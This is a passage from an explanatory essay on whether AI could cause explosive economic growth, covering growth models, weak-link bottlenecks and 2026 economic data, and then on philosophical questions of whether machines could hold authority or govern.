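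That would meet the usual definition of explosive growth even if growth didn't accelerate after the initial change and AI didn't improve itself. But this assumes that resources keep a constant share of income. If they became harder to replace as everything else grew, their share would rise and growth would slow. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit soon, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

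### Automating research alone

Suppose instead that AI did all the research while production still required people. Better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI to do research, but ideas would keep getting harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek take λ/β to be about one third for the whole economy, based on the published version of Bloom and colleagues' work. The ratio would have to be above 1 for automated research to sustain explosive growth on its own. At one third, automation raises technology's long-run growth rate only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

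The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing capacity of those chips had doubled about every ten months for six years, and another five years at that pace would multiply it by 64. If research effort rose 64-fold and stayed there, with λ/β at one third, technology would eventually be four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. At 2% growth a year, a fourfold gain takes 70 years. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every chip is used for research. The calculation also relies on a rough estimate of the brain's computation.

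The ratio of one third may also be too low for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths if researchers' average ability had not fallen as their numbers grew, and copies of a single AI model would avoid that decline. Trammell and Korinek add that AI researchers could be larger as well as more numerous, and could consider combinations of ideas too large for one person to hold in mind. None of this establishes that the ratio exceeds 1.

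However, research may need information that only economic activity generates, such as how a product performs in use or what people learn on the job. In that case, even a large number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

### Output that pays for more research

Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that partial automation of production and research can be enough for singular growth. In Trammell and Korinek's version, output is proportional to A·K^α, where A is now the level of technology and K is capital. The growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β)·K^ξ. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much capital contributes to production, and ξ (xi) measures how much it contributes to research.

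If people save a constant share of output, capital grows roughly in line with output, and solving for K gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). With α at one third, technology that is 1% better eventually leads to 1.5% more capital. Substituting this into the research equation gives the condition for singular growth:

ξ/(1−α) > β

Suppose β is 3.4 and machines do all the research, so ξ is 1. At today's α of about one third, the left side is only 1.5, so growth doesn't explode. For that to happen, α would have to be above about 0.71, which in this model means that machines do about 71% of the work in production. Automating production strengthens the research loop because the same advance in technology then yields more research equipment. This version of the model assumes that machines and people can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, the work that only people can do limits output much more strictly.

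### Feedback between sectors

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between sectors. Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.2 for computer chips and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Progress in chips is also useful in other fields, while better corn does little for chip design. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research and automation in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive.

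Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. Both loops are weak while people do all the research, because better software doesn't create more human researchers and more money mostly lets companies compete for the same people. When machines do the research, spending more money produces more research.

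Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, so their condition is about whether the growth rate keeps rising, not whether it is above 30%.

In a simplified version of this kind of model, the growth rate of technology in sector i is proportional to

A_i^(−β_i) × A_1^(φ_i1) × A_2^(φ_i2) × …

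Here A_i is the level of technology in sector i and β_i is how quickly ideas get harder to find there. The exponent φ_ij (phi) is the percentage by which research in sector i speeds up when technology in sector j improves by 1%. Dividing φ_ij by β_i gives how much further sector i could progress because of that improvement before its growth rate fell back to where it started. The feedback matrix is a table of these ratios for every pair of sectors.

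Suppose there are only two sectors, with these invented numbers:

| A 1% improvement in | supports this much progress in software | and this much in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Chips | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Neither sector can sustain its own growth, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. If software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, these gains together support 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7% of progress in software and 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8% in chips. Both figures are 0.9 times the original gains, so both growth rates fall.

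This common ratio, 0.9, is the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix. Only the mix of 3% and 2% gives both sectors the same ratio. The eigenvalue measures how strongly progress across the two sectors supports further progress, including each sector's effect on itself and its effect through the other. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1 and slows if it is below. With software alone and a fixed stock of chips, the matrix has a single entry, λ/β, so growth accelerates if λ exceeds β.

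Adding chip research raises the figure in this example from 0.7 to 0.9, which is still too low for growth to accelerate. Reinvested output can make up the difference. Suppose a 1% improvement in either sector raises output enough to pay for research that supports another 0.18% of progress in software and 0.12% in chips. Gains of 3% in software and 2% in chips, which already supported further gains of 2.7% and 1.8%, then support an extra 0.9% and 0.6%. The new totals of 3.6% and 2.4% are 1.2 times the original gains, so growth accelerates even though the returns to software research alone haven't changed.

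Showing that software's returns are below 1 would therefore rule out only an explosion that ran on software alone. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, add that higher output can also pay for data collection, so the economic loop could relieve some of the shortages that would stop a laboratory with fixed resources. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP. That spending could grow tenfold and still be less than a fifth of the economy. Eventually, though, it could keep growing quickly only if the economy did too.

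The economic loop also depends on AI being useful outside AI research. If AI became better only at improving algorithms, software progress could accelerate for a time without adding much to output, leaving little extra income to reinvest. In Davidson and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the boost to the wider economy likewise depends on companies deploying abundant intelligence throughout it.

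Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. Growth could therefore take off while people were still doing most of the work outside software.

No real economy could reach that point, so the six years indicate at most how soon the assumptions would have to fail. Such results are also very sensitive when the feedback is close to the threshold. In the two-sector example, growth dies away if the eigenvalue is 0.9 and continues without limit if it is 1.2, but estimates of the returns to software research alone differ by much more than the gap between those values.

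Davidson and colleagues also considered bottlenecks. They found that the result holds even if machines can't do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough. That condition may be harder to meet in hospitals and on building sites than in an AI laboratory.

### Why the wider loops are slower

The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly this happens. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. A developer can copy a better algorithm to existing computers almost at once, but a better chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured first, and making more chips requires new factories, machines and power supplies.

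The economic loop has further delays because a company has to use the new technology, sell what it produces, and invest the proceeds in equipment that takes time to build. If capital grows by 10% a year, it doubles in about seven years, whereas algorithmic efficiency has recently been doubling in months. Robots could shorten these delays by building factories and other robots, but someone would first have to build enough robots.

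These differences could make the takeoff uneven. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, automating AI research might still bring a burst of progress that fades within a year or two. Engineers could keep using the improved software to design chips and robots. Growth might accelerate again years later, once the slower loops had taken effect, and measuring only the first burst would not reveal this.

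### Which assumptions lead to which outcome

Trammell and Korinek's survey is the best guide to how much these results depend on their assumptions. The main cases are:

| What machines take over | Further assumptions | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No limit from natural resources | Keeps accelerating, without reaching infinity on any date |
| Production | Natural resources keep a constant share of income | Permanently higher rate |
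| Research | λ is less than β | Permanently higher rate |
| Research | λ equals β | Keeps accelerating, without reaching infinity on any date |
| Research | λ is greater than β | Singular |
| Research | Hard limit on how much research can happen at once | Permanently higher rate |
| Research | Innovators lose their profits too quickly | Could rise or fall |
| Both | The usual case if neither of the two preceding limits applies | Singular |

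When machines take over only research and λ is less than β, the permanently higher rate also depends on a growing population. Trammell and Korinek assume throughout that capital grows faster than population.

The hard limit in the table applies if research consists largely of steps that must be done in order. Even a million researchers can't start the next experiment until the previous one has finished. AI might raise the limit by making each step faster, but nobody knows by how much.

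Innovators profit only until a better product replaces theirs. If automated research made replacement almost immediate, companies would have little reason to pay for it. Aghion, Jones and Jones gave an example in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Faster progress in that stage shortens the time over which success in the other pays off, so companies invest less and growth falls. A government could weaken this effect by funding research itself, since public research doesn't depend on monopoly profits.

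Automating production matters more for explosive growth across the whole economy than one would expect from the debate about self-improving software. In the survey's models, it greatly raises growth even if technology advances at its ordinary pace, while automating only research produces anything from a fall in growth to a singularity. Faster research could also bring forward the machines that can do everyone's work.

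Fast growth would not necessarily raise wages. In these models, when machines can replace labour throughout the economy, labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages could still rise quickly if human work remained even slightly different from what machines do. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers and natural resources were scarce, wages could fall towards zero while output grew faster than ever.

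## Why the economy might not follow

Even if AI made software and research very cheap, the rest of the economy might hold growth back. Output depends on many different tasks, and doing more of one often can't make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that improve most slowly then limit overall growth, however productive the others become. A hospital with free, instant diagnosis would still need nurses, beds and surgeons, so it could treat only somewhat more patients.

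Economists often call such bottleneck tasks "weak links". Kremer developed the idea in 1993 as the "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### What unlimited software would be worth

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for output made from complementary tasks. With separate tasks, it is

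Y = (w₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to

1/Y = w₁/Y₁ + w₂/Y₂ + …

Suppose AI can do tasks with a combined weight of 20%, people do the other 80%, and every quantity starts at 1. If AI doubles the quantity of each of its tasks, total output rises by 11%. A tenfold increase raises output by 22%. As the increase grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and 1/Y approaches 0.8, so output can never rise by more than 25%.

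The 25% gain assumes everything else stays fixed. If the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks all moved to the remaining ones, and were just as productive there, output would rise by 56%, but this would still be a one-time gain.

Making some tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is those tasks' initial share of the economy's costs. Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to all the cognitive work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be about a third.

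| Elasticity σ | Gain in GDP from limitless software | Gain in GDP from limitless cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The gain from cognitive work is very sensitive to this choice, and there isn't much direct evidence for it. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. Using that range for tasks would raise the gain from 19% to between 31% and 50%.

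The 19% figure also doesn't account for displaced office workers taking other jobs. If they made up half of all workers, and all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48%, even with a σ of 0.3. Retraining every accountant as an electrician or a nurse would take years, so the true figure might be between 19% and 48%.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also gives a gain of 19%, but for replacing half of all economic inputs. With a σ of 0.3, replacing half of all inputs would give a gain of 35%. The blogger may have confused half of labour with half of all inputs, or the calculation may have used a σ of about 0.2.

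### Jones's slow explosion

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it distinctly possible that it will accelerate growth. But he expects weak links to delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. One reason is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

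US income per person kept growing at a long-run rate of about 2% a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Growth might have slowed without those inventions, and in Jones's more pessimistic scenario AI is the next one that keeps it at 2%.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, which made automating more tasks very valuable. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, they estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

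An unusual weakness of these estimates is that Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks industry had automated and when, a step they themselves call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the advantage shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. In one simulation, which continues the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

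According to the paper, its numbers may change. In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones put growth in 2040 at 13% in the faster simulation. Even the slower simulation is uncertain, because its rate of machine improvement comes from the estimates that relied on ChatGPT.

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its harms. Jones points out that breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. A model that was superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

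### Would automation reach the remaining tasks?

The usual reply is that today's weak links need not stay weak. The 25% limit in the first example applies only while people do the other 80% of tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, including building more machines, growth becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's own model.

If machines can never do 5% of tasks, limitless automation of the other 95% multiplies output by only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, in which the sectors that improve slowly take up more and more of an economy's spending.

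The last few per cent of tasks determine long-run growth, but the rate of automation matters more for the next two decades. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If σ is 0.3, machines are abundant and workers move freely, 30% annual growth would require automating about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate.

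Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey says different views of weak links largely explain why AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years while economists publish forecasts of output only 4% higher by 2040.

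A tenfold increase in the rate of automation is conceivable. Past automation usually needed a new machine for each task, while a single AI model can learn many kinds of office work at once, and copying it costs little. But the tasks that people still do are disproportionately those that were hard to automate. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly, more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

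Jobs also combine several tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. When a machine reads the scans, the other parts can become more valuable, until machines can do those too.

### Better algorithms without a richer economy

Getting better at AI research may also not make AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Narrow capability is enough to keep the software loop going, even if AI gets no better at running a factory or negotiating a contract.

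Broad capability accelerates only if the amount added by each gain in algorithmic efficiency doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose efficiency grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.2% to broad capability in the first year, 0.1% in the second and 0.05% in the third, broad capability grows by about 2% every year. Algorithmic progress is then accelerating rapidly, but this gives no reason to expect the economy to accelerate too.

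The contribution could shrink like this if AI kept improving at work that a program can check, such as much of AI research, but not at much else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring solutions to old puzzles in mathematics and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

They describe their clean division as a strong simplification. Mathematics and programming are useful well beyond AI research. An AI system good only at optimisation might also discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. If that happened, slow economic growth up to that point would have been a poor guide to what came next.

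A narrow acceleration could also be funded without an economic boom. A single AI company can buy more chips as its revenue grows, even if GDP hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening, although outside investment still covers most of AI companies' spending. Their revenue can't grow faster than the economy forever, and investors may want evidence that customers are producing more long before growth reaches that limit.

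### Institutions and slow adopters

AI may also be able to do a job long before anyone lets it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities. They say many heads of AI companies hold a contrasting view, "technological determinism", in which superintelligence will transform society by destroying such bottlenecks.

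Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI was "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which still allows for enormous effects. Their dispute with determinists is mainly over whether AI would behave like a tool that people have to fit into their institutions or like a separate, highly autonomous species.

In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) notes that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials. Neely finds similar obstacles inside companies, where approval chains and procurement rules now limit AI more than its capabilities do. Some of those rules exist for good reasons, so companies may regret removing them in a hurry.

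A fixed delay postpones faster growth, but limited capacity can prevent it. Suppose every drug trial takes eight years, but hospitals can run any number of them at once. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, ten times as many will finish their trials eight years later. But if there are only enough patients, doctors and regulators for the present number of trials, the number of new drugs will hardly rise, although better candidates might fail less often. The argument that institutions limit how fast the economy can grow is therefore strongest where their capacity is hard to expand.

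People who expect a faster transformation reply that AI companies won't have to wait for reluctant customers. New companies that use AI throughout could undercut established ones, and AI developers could enter other industries themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that reorganising a company around the limited models of the time took a lot of work, but that a future AI agent could join a company much like a new remote employee. Adoption might then jump after years of slow progress.

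If this happened, it would show up late in the overall growth rate. Suppose companies run by AI start with 1% of the economy and double their output every year, while everyone else grows by 2%. Total growth is 3% in the first year and 4% in the second, which would look like an ordinary period of strong growth. Total growth then reaches 15% in the fifth year and 38% in the seventh.

The example assumes that the new companies need little from the old ones and that their prices don't collapse as they expand. But as the use of computers rose enormously, their prices fell so fast that information technology's share of US value added has stayed roughly between 3% and 4.5% since 1985, according to Jones's slides.

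Bypassing slow adopters is also much easier in some industries than in others. A new company can sell bookkeeping or software directly to customers, but it can't run a hospital without a licence, connect a factory to the electricity grid without the utility, or build in a town that won't allow it. AI companies could lobby for new rules or move to more welcoming places, but both take time.

### The economic record of 2026

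The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Axios said this figure was revised upward because of consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out had fuelled. But people can spend heavily on data centres before the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% from a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the past two years.

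In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards US output. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI debatable and not large.

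Surveys of companies give a similar impression. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The productivity gain amounts to less than half a percentage point a year.

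Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that 37% of the 1,719 respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said AI contributed to their operating profits. This result is more favourable, but McKinsey asked a different question, and a contribution to profits can be very small. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

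Official output figures miss some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users valued the chatbots at substantially more than the companies' revenues. GDP would also largely miss the value of extra years of healthy life, which Conversable Economist suggests could matter more than faster growth.

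Workers' share of income has fallen. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The decline is consistent with machines replacing labour, but it began too early for recent AI to be the main cause. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

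Local opposition now limits data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local pushback led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through over three years. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

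Developers can often build somewhere else, so these refusals don't yet limit construction nationally. Arab News cites a Federal Reserve warning that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, which suggests that very large-scale construction continues. But if opposition spreads faster than developers can find new sites, it could slow both AI research and the wider economic loop.

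### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

One quarter's growth is weak evidence of whether growth is accelerating, so it helps to decide in advance which signs would suggest an approaching singularity. The economist William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his analysis, a singularity depends mainly on whether information can easily replace other goods and inputs. If it can, people should spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper. Productivity growth should also speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital.

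Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

The 2026 figures change little. Productivity growth of 2.1% is close to the historical average, so the productivity test still fails. Spending on information technology is a small share of value added after decades of falling prices, which is hard to reconcile with easy substitution. Capital's share of income still passes its test, but at the pace in Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2000 to 2023, it would take about 150 years to reach 100%.

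Tests like these are good at detecting a broad acceleration that has lasted several years, but much worse at predicting one, because they extrapolate from a period when AI could do less. A sudden improvement in broad capability, or a small group of fast-growing companies, could make the trends obsolete before the change appeared in national statistics.

In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from this decade's economic data which one the economy is on. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year. The third quarter's 4.3% is weak evidence for that simulation, because the figure covers only three months and isn't adjusted for population, and productivity over the whole year grew at half that rate. The simulation has income per person growing by more than 6% a year in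 2030. If growth is still near 2% then, machines across the economy will not have followed the computer industry's path on that schedule.

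## What it would mean for a machine to govern

Machines could come to govern even if economic growth never speeds up. Good's oracle and Dubarle's governing machine would have worked largely through advice and well-chosen moves not backed by force. Whether that counts as governing depends on how influence, power and authority differ.

### Influence, power and authority

Suppose a river is about to flood a town. A forecaster has influence, because her warning persuades some people to leave. The man who operates the only drawbridge has power, because he can keep everyone in by raising it. A retired teacher who starts telling people where to go has de facto authority, because people regularly follow her directions even though no law gives her any position. The mayor has legal authority to order an evacuation, and that authority is legitimate if the mayor has a right to exercise it. The law alone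 may not settle whether the mayor has that right, since a dictator's appointee could have every legal power without having a right to anyone's obedience.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power over people as, roughly, the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power need not be harmful. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people, which can exist even if nobody uses it. An AI system that controlled a city's electricity could have power over the residents without ever cutting anyone off, but it would have no authority over them if it gave no directives.

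Influence can also have the same effect as power. Bales points out that AI systems might affect the course of civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want. People would then willingly do what they might otherwise have resisted.

The word "authority" can be confusing because it can also mean an expert. *A Few Words on Authority* quotes Barden and Murphy, who distinguish a ruler who is in authority, and so entitled to command, from a person who is an authority, and so worthy of belief. An AI system could well become an authority on tax policy, but philosophers disagree about whether expertise could ever entitle someone to command.

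### Raz's case for following a better judge

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He had already given his main answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people who obey. On this account, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people, and its directives then replace their own weighing of those reasons. The authority is normally justified if people act on those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

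Raz's standard example is an arbitrator. Two people who can't settle a dispute agree to accept a third person's ruling. The arbitrator considers the merits of the case, and the two then act on the ruling. If each treated it as just one more argument to weigh, the dispute would still be unsettled.

It can make sense to stop weighing the reasons altogether. Suppose a minister picks the better of two policies 70% of the time, an AI system picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the minister overrules the system whenever they disagree, she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had no adviser. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right 80% of the time. She reaches 90% only by always following the system.

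Raz allowed that people might still reject clear mistakes, even small ones. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. The minister could likewise reject a budget that spent the same money twice.

This account seems to favour a very competent machine, because it doesn't require an authority to be human or elected. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record. Raz also thought that authority varied with the person and the subject. A machine might have authority over most patients about the doses of their medicines, but not over a pharmacologist who knew more. As the machine improved, it would gain authority over more people and on more subjects.

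Two conditions limit this. Raz held that in some matters, such as choosing friends, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and thinks the condition creates serious problems for Raz's account.

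For a chess program, the condition is easy to meet, because anyone can count its wins. It is much harder to meet for economic policy, because a country sees what happened after it took the machine's advice but not what would have happened otherwise. Even if people could score each decision, they would need to score many, because an adviser who is right only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Rost argues that the condition could fail entirely if the machine were so far beyond people that they couldn't judge its performance.

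Raz's account also leaves it unclear why a better guide would have a right to obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised this objection with the example of a financial expert. Someone might save far more for retirement by following the expert's instructions and would be foolish to ignore them, but ignoring them wouldn't wrong the expert.

### Estlund's reply

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund put the objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Rost applies this to machines, arguing that even if an AI system demonstrably produced better policies, that wouldn't settle whether it had a right to govern.

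Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but he argues that nobody may rule over people on grounds that some of them could reasonably reject. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so expertise can't supply the grounds. This argument is less convincing where a program can check the results. If a machine had produced hundreds of computer-checked proofs, it would be hard to reasonably doubt that it was good at mathematics. But suppose the machine recommends accepting higher unemployment to bring down inflation. A reasonable person could trust its forecast of both and still reject the recommendation, because the choice depends on how much each one matters.

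Estlund then has to explain why a majority should be the boss, since the people it outvoted didn't agree either. He compares an election to a jury trial. A proper trial can give a verdict authority even when the verdict is mistaken, partly because trials tend to get things right. He argues that democracy is a fair procedure that tends to make better decisions than chance, and that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept it on those grounds. The argument depends heavily on whose point of view counts as reasonable, because anyone who could dismiss all of an expert's doubters as unreasonable could use it to put the expert in charge.

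Estlund also accepts that people can have a duty to obey without having agreed to it. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses, but Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to refuse it. A machine directing rescuers after an earthquake might have authority for the same reason, so Estlund's question doesn't rule out machine authority in every case.

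His reply also covers only the right to rule. People could accept it completely and still follow all of a machine's recommendations because each one looked better than the alternatives. The machine would then have de facto authority even though nobody had committed the expert/boss fallacy.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished between oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue goals in the world without waiting for instructions. A chatbot is a weak oracle, and a coding agent that finishes one task and stops is a weak genie. A trading program that runs indefinitely to make money fits the definition of a sovereign, though it controls only one account.

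A machine's type doesn't determine how much it controls. Despite its name, a "sovereign" may govern nobody, as with an automatic system that cools a building for years without instructions. An oracle could have far more effect if a president asked it every morning which orders to give and then gave them. Bostrom recognised that the types were less distinct than they looked, because people can carry out an oracle's plan one step at a time, and a genie with a sufficiently broad command behaves much like a sovereign.

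Han's classification, which Rost summarises, is about the arrangement around the machine. It asks whether AI governance is binding and whether it comes from a democratic process. Some possible examples are:

| | Democratic process | No democratic process |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Software applies a benefits formula that parliament passed | A company's software sets its drivers' pay |
| Non-binding | An elected assembly commissions forecasts | A commercial chatbot gives financial advice |

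Han considers binding, non-democratic arrangements the most pressing problem. Rost classifies rule by a superintelligent machine as such an arrangement, even if the machine had a limited mandate.

The classification helps identify which arrangements need a democratic justification and lack one. It is less useful when a machine only gives advice, because people may not dare to reject a recommendation even if it is formally non-binding. An elected leader could also adopt a machine through a democratic process without voters discussing the machine's goals.

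### A test of who governs

To identify who governs in practice, it helps to ask whether the outcome would change if the human in charge disagreed with the machine, and whether that person could bear the consequences of disagreeing.

How often they agree isn't enough to answer either question. A minister who has accepted all of a hundred recommendations may have checked each one and found it sound, or she may have been afraid to refuse. The difference would appear only if she objected to one.

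A machine that people can't resist doesn't necessarily govern them. A driver can't change a red traffic light and may be fined for ignoring it, but the city's engineers can change its timing, so they and the council that employs them are in control. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* classifies possible futures by Aristotle's two questions, who rules and for whose benefit. Its category for a single dominant ruler includes both an AI system and an organisation that controls one. These should be kept apart, because if the organisation can redirect the system whenever it likes, the organisation rules.

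The test also assumes that people can form their own views. If a machine has shaped what the minister knows and wants, she may never disagree with it, and asking what would happen if she did would reveal little about its influence.

Satellite navigation influences most drivers without governing them. The device may be an authority on the fastest route, but a driver who prefers another road can take it, usually with a delay of a few minutes. A courier whose employer punishes every departure from the suggested route has little choice but to follow it. In that case the employer has the authority and uses the device to exercise it. If a navigation company's software sends thousands of cars down a quiet street, the residents' objections change nothing unless the company or the local council acts. The company has some power over the residents, although it has never given them an instruction.

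In a central bank, a forecasting model might predict inflation for different interest rates, but a committee usually chooses the rate. Members of the Bank of England's committee regularly vote against one another, and the majority can depart from the forecast. They can do this because they have fixed terms and a legal duty to use their own judgement. The model could still have a strong influence if every member relied on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many standard models largely left out banks, so a committee that used only those models might have missed the danger without any member feeling overruled.

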